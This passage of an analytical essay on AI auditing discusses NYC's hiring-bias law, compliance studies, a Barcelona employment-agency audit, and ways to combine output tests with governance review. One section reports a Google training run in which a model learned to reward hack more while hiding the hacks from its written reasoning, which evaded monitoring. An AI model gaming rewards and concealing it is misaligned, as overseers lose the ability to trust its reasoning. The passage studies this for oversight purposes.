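A broad audit may also be shallow. The AstraZeneca audit took about 2,000 person-hours and included no technical tests. Splitting that time evenly across the four risks and the three areas of models, hardware and governance would leave about 167 hours for each of the 12 combinations, or roughly four weeks of one person's time. METR spent ten weeks, though not full time, on part of one risk. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is no better than giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team.

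Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor coordinate specialists in fields such as biology and information security. That makes sense, but there are few specialists to hire. They estimate that the organisations dedicated to testing frontier AI for safety together have only a few hundred full-time employees. They warn that when several firms share an audit, it can become unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Until there are more auditors, it seems better to investigate a few serious risks thoroughly and state which parts of the company nobody examined.

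Critics can also object that the method suits only a handful of rich companies. It is designed mainly for developers that keep their model weights private, and it assumes conditions in developed, mostly Western countries. Brundage and colleagues know of no case in which outsiders tested a Chinese frontier system before its release. The method also excludes businesses that use or adapt someone else's model without significantly extending its abilities, and many sellers of hiring software would fall into this group.

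Brundage and colleagues reply that an improvement at a frontier developer benefits every product built on its models, and that an audit of such a product is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. They accept that risky uses such as hiring or medicine also need their own audits, so their proposal complements the application audits that Mökander and colleagues recommend.

Even a frontier company may claim only that it "thought about safety" before releasing a model, and confirming such a claim is nearly worthless. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge companies against laws and industry best practice as well as their own promises. But they concede that current laws contain few substantive standards and generally require a developer to have a safety policy without specifying in much detail what the policy must achieve.

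## The case that audits reassure without correcting

Sceptics are not surprised that a company could pass an audit by showing that it "thought about safety". They argue that audits reassure people more than they protect them, and that a broader audit may only be more convincing, without improving safety.

### Comfort, legitimacy and displacement

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997), the source of the phrase "ritual of verification", describes how audits in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors can seldom check the work itself, because they can't judge every lesson or operation, so they check whether the organisation has a system for checking it. Staff learn to produce the records that auditors want. When a scandal shows that an audit missed something, people tend to call for more auditing.

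Mökander draws a more positive lesson from Power, that regular, transparent audits can help parties with competing interests trust one another even though no audit removes every risk. A sceptic would reply that this trust is worth having only if the company deserves it.

The sociologist Mona Sloane raised a related worry about AI in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* (2021), written while New York City was considering a law on hiring software. There was no agreement on what an AI audit had to include, so a company could commission a weak one and use it to legitimise a harmful system. A tool that claims to read an applicant's personality from a video, for example, might select men and women at the same rate without measuring personality at all.

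The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, went further in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023). It argued that audits reduce accountability to a technical exercise, let big companies help set the terms, and leave outsiders to find the harm. It preferred firm limits on what companies may do, and wanted them to show that they are not causing harm. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by someone who works with the campaign group ControlAI, similarly argues that safety tests of advanced models "move the burden of proof away from AI Corporations".

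These critics claim that audits are badly done, that they have no consequences, and that they displace stronger rules. Each claim needs its own evidence. Better methods would improve a bad audit, but even a flawless audit achieves little if nobody acts on it. And an audit that leads a company to fix its product might still have prevented a ban that would have served the public better.

### What Local Law 144 requires

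New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the rule in July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

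The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) also requires the employer to tell candidates at least ten business days in advance which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer generally doesn't have to provide one.

The bias audit tests only the tool's outputs. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or scores them above the median, and then works out the impact ratios. The law doesn't require anyone to examine how the employer chose the tool or what recruiters do with its scores. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) criticises the law for leaving out this wider process.

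Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate for men can comply by publishing that figure. But other discrimination laws still apply, and publishing could give a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case could cost much more, so an employer with a bad result may decide that hiding it is cheaper.

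### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision.

Two employers could buy the same software and have different duties. If one says that its recruiters give the software's score less weight than an interview, that employer needs no audit. A rejected applicant has no practical way to check this claim, and the law offers no formal procedure for challenging the employer's decision.

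In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how employers were responding. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched, as a job seeker might, for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then verified what the students had found and wrote to the employers. They counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices, but only 11 with both.

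| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not listing jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some may not use the software and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover their use of it. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the rest are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

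Galdón-Clavell reports that 5% of "covered employers" had posted audits, but the 5% is a share of the employers in the sample, which came mostly from organisations that had hired Cornell University graduates. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the sampled employers the law covered.

### What the published audits leave out

The published results looked good. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, so 97.7% met the four-fifths threshold. Elsewhere the paper gives the figure as 96% of reports, and later papers have repeated the 96%. It can't be a share of the reports, since there were only 18, or 13 without duplicates. The error is small and does not change the argument.

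A more serious problem is that employers may publish mainly good results. Auditors told interviewers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began searching, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8.

Selective publication can make audit results look better overall than they are. Suppose 200 employers commission audits and half get a bad result. If 90 of the employers with good results publish them, but only 10 of those with bad results do, 90% of the published audits will show good results.

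Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later analysed all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Finding them took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers and auditors had also replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, which made it hard to see whether a tool had improved. The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

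Many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the true ratio would be

(40/120) ÷ (50/100) = 0.67

If all 20 were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1. A reader who sees only the 0.8 cannot know which is closer to the truth. Gerchick and colleagues found that the audited tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule once the missing data are taken into account. They also criticised auditors' use of test data and their failure to explain how they combined figures.

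An employer could comply with the law without proving that its software was free of racial and gender bias. Some early news coverage said the law required that proof, which is the false comfort Sloane had warned about.

### The Comptroller's review and what has changed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025.

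DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the agency. DCWP had also checked 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and identified at least 17 potential problems. DCWP staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

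DCWP's struggles are understandable, given that it described itself in City of New York testimony as "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". But relying on complaints would have been difficult even with that expertise, because job seekers can rarely tell that an employer has wrongly decided the law doesn't apply.

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write clearer procedures and, where appropriate, conduct interviews and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. It has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency also has more money and staff and a new research and data analysis division. The law firm advises companies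 to list their automated hiring tools now. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

These changes make enforcement more likely, but they are not evidence that DCWP has penalised anyone under Local Law 144. Even with more inspectors, the law would still set no score that a tool must reach to pass an audit.

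### How the sceptics' claims hold up in New York

Evidence from New York supports the claim that audits are badly done. The published audits have serious gaps, and the city's checks missed most of the potential problems that the Comptroller found.

The claim that audits have no consequences is mostly right here. One employer, however, told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The researchers think the law is most likely to work in this way, by making employers consider whether they need the software. Applicants may not benefit, because human recruiters may be more biased than the tool they replace.

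There is much less evidence that Local Law 144 displaced a stronger rule. The law left federal discrimination law in place, and nobody knows what the City Council would have passed otherwise. Audits and bans can also coexist, as in the EU's AI Act, which requires assessments of high-risk systems and prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. New York's experience does not establish AI Now's argument, though the argument could still be true of lobbying and political attention, which are harder to measure.

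### The Belfer study of 1,120 findings

New York's law concerns hiring tools and sets no pass mark, so it may be an unusually weak case. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines more directly whether companies act on what outsiders find. Stephen Casper, who also led the paper on black-box access, wrote it with three colleagues.

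They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. From these they extracted 1,120 distinct findings and narrowed them down:

- 211 findings were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.
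- 154 of those 179, or 86%, had no specific and proportionate response on the public record.

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. By this standard, companies responded to 25 significant risks. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

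The definition has to be strict so that outsiders can verify a response. But a company could fix a fault quietly and still be counted in the 86%. If companies had done this for half of those 154 findings, the share without a response would fall to 43%. Readers cannot tell from the study how often this happened. Anthropic's corrections to its sabotage report after METR's questions might not count as a response either, because the company changed a document and not the model or its safeguards.

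Public records are also a poor guide to what evaluators and companies say to each other. Brundage and colleagues note that the documents companies publish with new models often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details about their methods. Poor reporting could make companies look less responsive than they are. It could also hide adverse findings, in which case the 1,120 would be incomplete.

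The study therefore shows that the public usually has no way to confirm that companies acted on serious warnings, but it doesn't prove that companies ignore 86% of them. Most of these evaluations were probably not full audits, and many may have lacked a governance review that could have traced what the company did after receiving the finding.

### More evidence or more ritual

A governance review would fix some of what went wrong in New York, because it could uncover facts that don't appear in a table of impact ratios. A reviewer inside an employer could ask for a list of all its hiring software and the reasons for treating any tool as not covered by the law. If the employer said that recruiters only consulted a score, the reviewer could check how often they overruled it. The reviewer might also find an audit that the employer had paid for and never published.

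The Comptroller's review is a good example of how useful it can be to combine tests with a review of management. Its staff made test calls to see what the complaint system did, examined the agency's procedures, and repeated the agency's checks of the 32 bias audits. The review provided some of the best evidence that audits reassure without correcting, and it led the agency to promise changes.

But a governance review on its own is the kind of audit Power criticised, and it can reward a company for good paperwork when its products are no safer. Mökander also warns that safety audits can become box-ticking, which wastes resources and may increase the risk of accidents by creating a false sense of security.

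Confidentiality makes it harder to tell when an audit reassures without correcting anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators who work inside AI companies, warns that an exit clause can let a developer keep adverse findings from the public, who may then learn only that a review took place. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted better terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. They gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval, though METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission.

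Governance review can make audits more accurate and help explain why a fault persists, but it gives nobody the power to make a company fix that fault. It also does not address AI Now's objection that some systems should be banned.

### Audits that reduced harm

Defenders of audits reply that food, aviation and financial audits have never eliminated accidents or fraud, and that nobody proposes abolishing them for that reason. Mökander makes this point about food safety audits, which can reduce the risk of incidents but not remove it. Sceptics point to a peanut plant in Georgia that a private auditor rated "superior" in 2008. The same year, the plant's products began to spread salmonella in an outbreak linked to nine deaths.

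Neither a single failure nor a simple comparison of audited and unaudited companies can show whether audits help on average. Airlines that pass the industry's main safety audit tend to have fewer accidents, but careful airlines may be more likely to seek the audit.

Randomised experiments avoid this problem. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. He told a random selection of them in advance that government auditors were certain to examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. To measure theft, engineers took samples of the finished roads and estimated what they should have cost. Telling villages that they would be audited reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points, but around a fifth still went missing.

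Workplace inspections have had similar results. The economist David Levine and two colleagues reported in 2012 that randomly chosen safety inspections in California reduced injuries by 9.4%, with no detectable loss of jobs.

These experiments refute the idea that audits are always empty rituals. They are weaker evidence for AI audits, because missing gravel is easier to measure than most harms from software. The people being audited also had reason to worry about the result, since officials read the Indonesian findings aloud at village meetings and California's inspectors could impose fines. An employer in New York can publish an impact ratio that shows a large disparity and still comply with Local Law 144, so the law's poor record is little evidence of what an audit with real penalties could achieve.

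## Whether each kind of evidence finds what the other misses

Even an audit backed by real penalties can correct only the faults it finds. Adding a governance review to output tests costs money and can delay a release, so it is worthwhile only if the review catches faults that the tests miss, or explains faults well enough for someone to fix them. Hardly anyone has measured how often either happens, but a simple example shows what a study would need to measure.

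### What a second check adds

Suppose there are 1,000 hiring systems on the market and 200 of them, or 20%, have a serious fault. An auditor tests them all. The tests miss 40% of the faulty systems and pass 95% of the sound ones, so 80 faulty systems and 760 sound ones pass. An employer who buys one of these systems has a

80 ÷ (80 + 760) = 9.5%

chance of getting a faulty one.

The auditor then reviews the governance behind every system that passed. Used alone, this review would miss half of all faulty systems and pass 90% of sound ones. If its errors are independent of the tests' errors, a fault the tests missed is no harder for the auditor to find than any other. The auditor then catches 40 of the 80 remaining faulty systems and passes 684 of the 760 sound ones, which cuts the risk that a passed system is faulty to 40 ÷ 724, or 5.5%.

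But independence is a strong assumption. If the reviewer passes every faulty system that the tests missed, all 80 stay on the market. The review still rejects 76 sound systems, so 80 of the 764 systems that pass both checks are faulty. The risk to employers would then be 10.5%, slightly higher than with the tests alone.

The review misses 100 of the 200 faulty systems. Those 100 could include all of the 80 that the tests missed, or none of them, and the review's error rates would be the same in either case.

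| Faulty systems the review catches, out of the 80 the tests missed | Faulty systems that pass both | Sound systems that pass both | Risk after passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 684 | 0% |
| 40 (independent errors) | 40 | 684 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 72 | 684 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 80 | 684 | 10.5% |

If the review catches only eight, it rejects 10% of the faulty systems that reach it and 10% of the sound ones, which is no better than rejecting systems at random. To lower the risk, it has to reject the faulty ones at a higher rate. The number of faulty systems per sound one after both checks is

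(0.20 ÷ 0.80) × (0.40 ÷ 0.95) × (*m* ÷ 0.90)

where *m* is the share of the faults missed by the tests that the review misses too. Researchers could estimate every other number by studying the two checks separately. To estimate *m*, they have to run both checks on the same systems and find out which systems were really faulty.

*m* is hard to guess from first principles. If a company left older applicants out of its data, both the tester who uses the data and the reviewer who reads a description of it may overlook them, which raises *m*. But some faults rarely show up in outputs yet leave a clear written record, such as an email in which a manager overrules a tester, and these lower *m*.

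### An audit of Barcelona's employment agency

Few published audits have studied both outcomes and process in the same system. Galdón-Clavell did so at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which helps employers fill vacancies. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and draw up shortlists. The data contain about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

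The audit divides the service into seven stages and asks what the agency could check afterwards.

| Stage | What happens | What the agency cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | Whether the requirements were fair, since it has no procedure for reviewing them |
| 2 | One analyst takes charge of it | Whether analysts make consistent decisions |
| 3 | The analyst chooses filters and keywords | Which keywords the analyst used |
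| 4 | TalentClue searches its profiles | How it matches and ranks them, and which filters the analyst applied |
| 5 | TalentClue returns some of the profiles | Who was left out |
| 6 | The analyst picks a shortlist | Why the analyst included or rejected anyone |
| 7 | The employer interviews and hires | What happened to most of the people on the shortlist |

Overall, men and women appeared to be hired at about the same rate. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. However, the agency did not systematically collect data on what employers did with its shortlists, so this result is based on incomplete records.

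The shortlists, which the agency controlled, looked less equal once Galdón-Clavell broke the results down.

| Entries compared | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
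| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women were also matched with lower-paid vacancies. The minimum salary of these vacancies averaged €16,492 for women and €17,639 for men. Women's average was lower in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was significant in 12 of them. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of the shortlists.

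Some of the other results are weaker. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of entries from non-binary candidates, against 11.89% for men, but there were only 285 such entries, of which about ten were shortlisted. None of these candidates reached an employer, but very few candidates of any kind did. At the rate for Spanish candidates, 0.518%, there would be about a 23% chance that nobody in a group of 285 reached an employer. Candidates from other EU countries had a little over half the shortlisting rate of Spanish candidates, but the data could not show whether language or unrecognised qualifications explained this.

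The audit found no candidates aged 55 or over in the data, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Comparing groups within the data could not have revealed this, because the missing group had no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by checking the data against an official labour survey. Older people may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the dataset.

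### What the outcome data and the process each revealed

Studying the process revealed problems that a table of selection rates would not show. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded when they did, so an analyst could have excluded every woman from a search without any record of it. The vendor gave neither the agency nor the auditor its matching rules, the weights behind them or the results of any fairness tests. Analysts followed no written criteria when they chose a shortlist.

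Knowing the process also helped with interpreting the numbers. Galdón-Clavell rejects the idea that the gap in full-time jobs reflects a preference among women for part-time work, because analysts, not candidates, decided who was matched with which vacancy. This is a good use of both kinds of evidence, but the argument is weaker than it sounds, because analysts may have acted on preferences in candidates' profiles. One of the paper's charts also refers to the salary of the role "applied to", which suggests that candidates may have chosen some roles themselves.

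Neither kind of evidence established why the gaps existed. They could come from the mix of candidates, TalentClue's filters or the analysts' choices, and the audit could not separate their effects. The data did not cover candidates' skills or experience. Analysts shortlisted graduates at much lower rates than people who had only finished high school, and most of the graduates were women, so a bias against overqualified candidates could account for part of the gender gap. The governance review could not provide the causal explanation that defenders of such reviews say they offer, because the agency had not kept the relevant records and the vendor would not give access to its own.

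The paper presents five disparities that an audit limited to a model's outputs would miss:

- the gap in mid-salary jobs
- the salary gaps within sectors
- the gap in full-time jobs
- the disadvantage for women aged 46 to 55
- the absence of people aged 55 and over

All five came from outcome data. An auditor could have found every one with the same spreadsheet and a labour survey, without studying how the agency worked. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact at pymetrics in much the same way, by examining each position separately. The Barcelona audit therefore shows the value of a careful output test over a crude one at least as clearly as the value of studying the process.

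The paper's claim that an audit of the kind New York requires would have cleared the system is doubtful. New York's auditors measure whom a tool selects or scores, which is closer to shortlisting than to hiring. The overall gender gap in shortlisting was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 points in 2022, so a simple comparison at that stage would probably have revealed a problem in the earlier years. The map of the seven stages helped by showing that shortlisting was the stage to check.

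Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas.ai, an audit firm, and recommends continuous evaluation with support from outside providers, a service such a firm could sell. Funding from an EU research project limited the audit to bias and fairness. The audit flagged governance and privacy as risks to follow up but did not assess them separately, so it was a thorough output test with a partial governance review.

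The paper also reports that 24% of records lack the candidate's gender, which is hard to reconcile with its counts of more than 240,000 entries each for men and women. Those counts would leave fewer than 17,000 of the 497,000 entries without a gender. The 24% may refer to people rather than entries. If 24% of the gender data is missing, including it could shift ratios as close to the threshold as 0.79.

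### Google's mistaken training penalty

Google's account of a training mistake is a smaller but clearer example, because Google had the records that Barcelona lacked. During training, a developer rewards a model for good solutions, but the model sometimes learns to exploit flaws in the grading instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. These shortcuts are often explicit in the reasoning a model writes before answering, so developers and auditors read that reasoning to catch them.

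*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong.

| Evidence | What happened during training | What it suggests by itself |
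|---|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% | The model is taking fewer shortcuts |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% | The model is taking more shortcuts |
| Share of hacks the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | The reasoning has become a worse guide to what the model does |

If the signs in the solutions rise in proportion to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the original 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the 126, so silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

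An auditor who read only the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but checking the solutions would have shown that there was none, even without access to the training records. The solutions alone could not show why the model had stopped mentioning its shortcuts. The training record suggested that the penalty was the cause. A comparable run in which the training process had no access to the model's reasoning supported this explanation, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

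The explanation matters because it changes the remedy. A developer who saw the extra hacking but didn't know that the model's reasoning had already been penalised might penalise it harder, which would probably teach the model to hide more. An auditor who knew about the penalty would also stop being reassured when the reasoning didn't mention hacking. METR had the same concern when it asked Anthropic about its training.

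Google had the data and expertise to estimate the effect from a small earlier run that did not belong to any production model. The case shows that a training record can explain what tests cannot. It gives little evidence of how often an outside auditor would obtain such a record or know which one to request.

### Where researchers have looked

Barcelona and Google are only two cases, and neither was chosen at random. The wider literature offers little systematic evidence on this question because most of it concentrates on models.

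*Responsible AI Measures Dataset for Ethics Evaluation of AI Systems* (Rismani and colleagues, 2025) lists 791 measures that researchers use to evaluate AI. According to Davis and colleagues, just over 57% of the measures target the model and only 3%, or about 24, target the full system, which includes the filters around the model, the people who use it and the software that passes it data.

Davis and colleagues looked for audits that do cover these connections. They open with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The danger came from the combination of control software that Boeing had updated without adequate review and training that had not prepared pilots to counter the resulting errors.

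They chose their 58 documents from 4,259 and group the connections by where they occur, illustrating each with a medical example:

- Between parts of one system, an interface might garble patients' records on their way to a diagnostic model.
- Between a system and its setting, doctors might misuse the model's advice when deciding whom to treat first.
- Between AI systems, one model's summary of a patient's history might mislead another that predicts the patient's risk.

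A test of the diagnostic model alone could be flawless and miss all of these, which is how abstraction errors arise.

Even in this selected group, 69% of the 58 documents assessed technical performance, the usual measure. Six assessed compatibility, meaning whether the connected parts work together. Five assessed completeness, for example whether the data include every category of patient the model needs. Only four assessed oversight, meaning whether someone has and uses the authority to overrule the system. One of the four examined whether social workers changed their judgement of a child's risk after seeing an algorithm's score. To answer that, an auditor has to compare decisions made with and without the score and know who is allowed to disagree with it.

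Only about a quarter of the documents discussed outside vendors' involvement, although the Barcelona audit shows that a vendor's refusal can quickly halt an investigation. The search took place in November 2024, so it missed later work, including the Barcelona audit.

These counts show where researchers have looked, but not what they would find elsewhere. Aiming most measures at models would make sense if tests of models caught nearly every serious fault. The Boeing crashes and the pymetrics results suggest that they don't, but nobody can estimate *m* from a count of measures.

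### Studies that could settle it

In their Carnegie Mellon framework, Kim and colleagues grade both process and outcomes because they think the two provide "complementary but incomplete signals" about a system. They assume, without testing it, that governance shapes how a system behaves, a premise they call widely accepted. The premise is plausible, but nobody knows how strong the connection is in general, and pymetrics had a sensible process and still produced adverse impact in about one position in ten.

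The study they sketch would randomly assign organisations to use their framework or another approach, help them fix what it found, and follow their systems over time. That would show whether the whole package works, but it would not isolate the effect of better governance, because an organisation might improve only by fixing faults that the auditors' technical checks found.

A narrower experiment could test whether a particular control changes a system's outputs. Researchers could recruit companies that want to adopt the control, such as a rule that an independent team must test every hiring model for bias before its release. Half of the companies, chosen at random, would adopt it immediately and the rest a year later. Testers who did not know which companies had adopted the rule would then measure the impact ratios of each new release. Because both groups wanted the control, any lasting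 difference between them would probably come from the control rather than from the kind of company that wants it. A large firm could run a version of this across its business areas, though staff who talk to one another might spread the control early.

Even if good governance improves systems, reviewers might not find the faults that tests miss. To measure how much the two kinds of findings overlap, researchers could assemble older systems, including some whose faults have since come to light and some that have performed well, and restore their files as they stood at release. One team would test each system and another would review its governance, with neither knowing the system's history or the other team's results. The researchers would count the faults each team found and the sound systems each rejected. A third team could do a combined audit in the same total number of hours, so that any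 advantage wouldn't come merely from taking longer.

Fifty faulty systems could be enough for this study. If the tests missed 40% of them, the reviewers would face about 20 faults that the testers had missed. If they found ten, the 95% range for their true success rate would be roughly 27% to 73%, well above the 10% at which the review in the earlier example breaks even. If they found none, their true success rate would be unlikely to exceed about 14%.

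Waiting for faults to emerge in audited systems would take far longer. Researchers would need to follow about 680 systems that had passed only the tests and 680 that had passed both the tests and the governance review to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in risk from 9.5% to 5.5% at the usual significance level. That is far more than the 116 published bias audits that Gerchick and colleagues could find in New York.

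The smaller study also has a weakness, because it can include only faults that somebody eventually noticed and so can't measure how many all the methods miss. Companies with embarrassing files are also less likely to share them. Planting faults in working systems would solve both problems, but a planted fault leaves no emails or minutes for a reviewer to find, so researchers would have to invent them.

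### Combining the evidence into one conclusion

An auditor with both kinds of evidence still has to draw one conclusion from them, and the rule for combining them can cancel the benefit of collecting both.

The simplest rule for combining the two kinds of evidence is a weighted score. Suppose a hiring system treats women badly and scores 40 out of 100 on output tests, but scores 95 on governance. With equal weights, its overall score is 67.5. If the pass mark is 60, the system passes because the company's excellent paperwork offsets the poor test results.

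In the most lenient version, a pass on either part is enough. If the two checks in the earlier example make independent errors, 70% of the faulty systems and 99.5% of the sound ones would then pass. That is 140 faulty systems and 796 sound ones, which leaves a risk of

140 ÷ (140 + 796) = 15.0%

compared with 9.5% for the tests alone. The auditor would have done more work, gathered useful evidence and given employers worse advice. Scores are still handy for tracking whether a company improves from year to year, provided the report also gives the score for each part.

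Requiring a minimum on every part prevents this. A hiring system would have to pass both the tests and the review, as in the calculation that cut the risk to 5.5%. However, this also rejects more systems that are sound. In that example, the tests alone reject 40 of the 800 sound systems, while the two checks together reject 116. The number rises as auditors add parts, which is why the Carnegie Mellon framework, with a rating that depends on the lowest of 82 grades, is so strict. Auditors also can't tell from minimums whether the parts overlap. Two passes may look like two reasons for confidence even if both rest on the same flawed dataset.

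In a structured argument, often called an assurance case, the auditor states the main conclusion, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each along with what would disprove it. Davis and colleagues describe assurance cases as a common approach to auditing. For a hiring system, the conclusion might be that it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men at every salary level. This depends on several claims:

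- The tests measured selection rates at each salary level.
- The applicants in the tests resemble the people who really apply.
- Employers are using the version that the auditor tested.
- Nobody overrides the results by filtering on sex.

Output tests support the first claim, while the others also need records such as change logs and search histories. If the same dataset supports two of the claims, the auditor can see that an error in it would weaken both. To cite the drop in talk about hacking as a sign of better behaviour in Google's case, an auditor would have had to claim that training had put no pressure on the model's reasoning, and then ask for the training record.

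A skilled writer can make a company's weak argument sound convincing, two auditors may judge the same argument differently, and customers cannot easily compare one argument with another. Someone who did not write the argument should therefore try to build the strongest case for the opposite conclusion.

A sensible compromise is to use a structured argument for the overall conclusion and set minimum standards where strong results elsewhere should not offset a failure, such as serious harm to one group or having no way to turn the system off. In Barcelona, no record showed whether anyone had filtered candidates by sex. A structured argument would have exposed the lack of evidence for the claim that nobody had, which a respectable overall score could have hidden.

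## How far an audit can measure effects on users

Auditors can use tests and records to check claims about a system or the company behind it, but claims about how the system affects people are harder to support. For example, a company with exemplary records could build a chatbot that answers every test question well but makes its users lonelier, and neither the answers nor the records would necessarily show this.

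### Which effects belong in an audit

Mökander wants audits to follow how AI affects users and societies "in applied settings over time". Auditors who share this view argue that harm often depends on what people do with an output. At a conference in Barcelona, Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, said that most of the risk his firm finds arises where an algorithm interacts with a person, according to Computer Weekly's *Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits*. To assess that risk, an auditor has to ask the person how they understand and use the output.

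Brundage and colleagues include only harms that can be directly linked to what a company did or failed to do. Their list includes emotional dependence on a chatbot and chatbot-induced psychosis. It excludes loss of skills, economic transformation, and society's greater vulnerability to power cuts as it comes to rely on AI. This limit is practical because a company can change a chatbot that encourages dependence, but no single company decides how much a whole profession relies on AI. Brundage and colleagues don't oppose audits of these wider changes, and suggest that transparency rules for companies could help people study them.

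Auditors often lack a baseline even for emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues found that company policies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI only partly cover this kind of harm. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not cover it. An auditor who measured dependence would have little basis for deciding how much is too much.

The narrowest option is to audit only specific claims that an auditor can verify. Under New York's hiring law, for example, the auditor calculates impact ratios but does not examine what happens to rejected applicants. A second auditor can repeat the calculation, and neither has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Michael Veale, a digital rights academic, raised a related concern in Barcelona, objecting to lawmakers who leave value-laden choices about fundamental rights to the bodies that write technical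 standards. But he also warned against separating the technical from the political, and even a narrow audit involves a political choice, because whoever chooses the claim decides which harms the audit covers.

A claim about how an AI system affects people's lives can be narrow. For example, "The new version of this chatbot makes its users no lonelier than the old one" specifies an outcome and a comparison, so evidence could refute it. Whether an auditor can check such a claim depends on the methods available.

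### Complaints and audits by users

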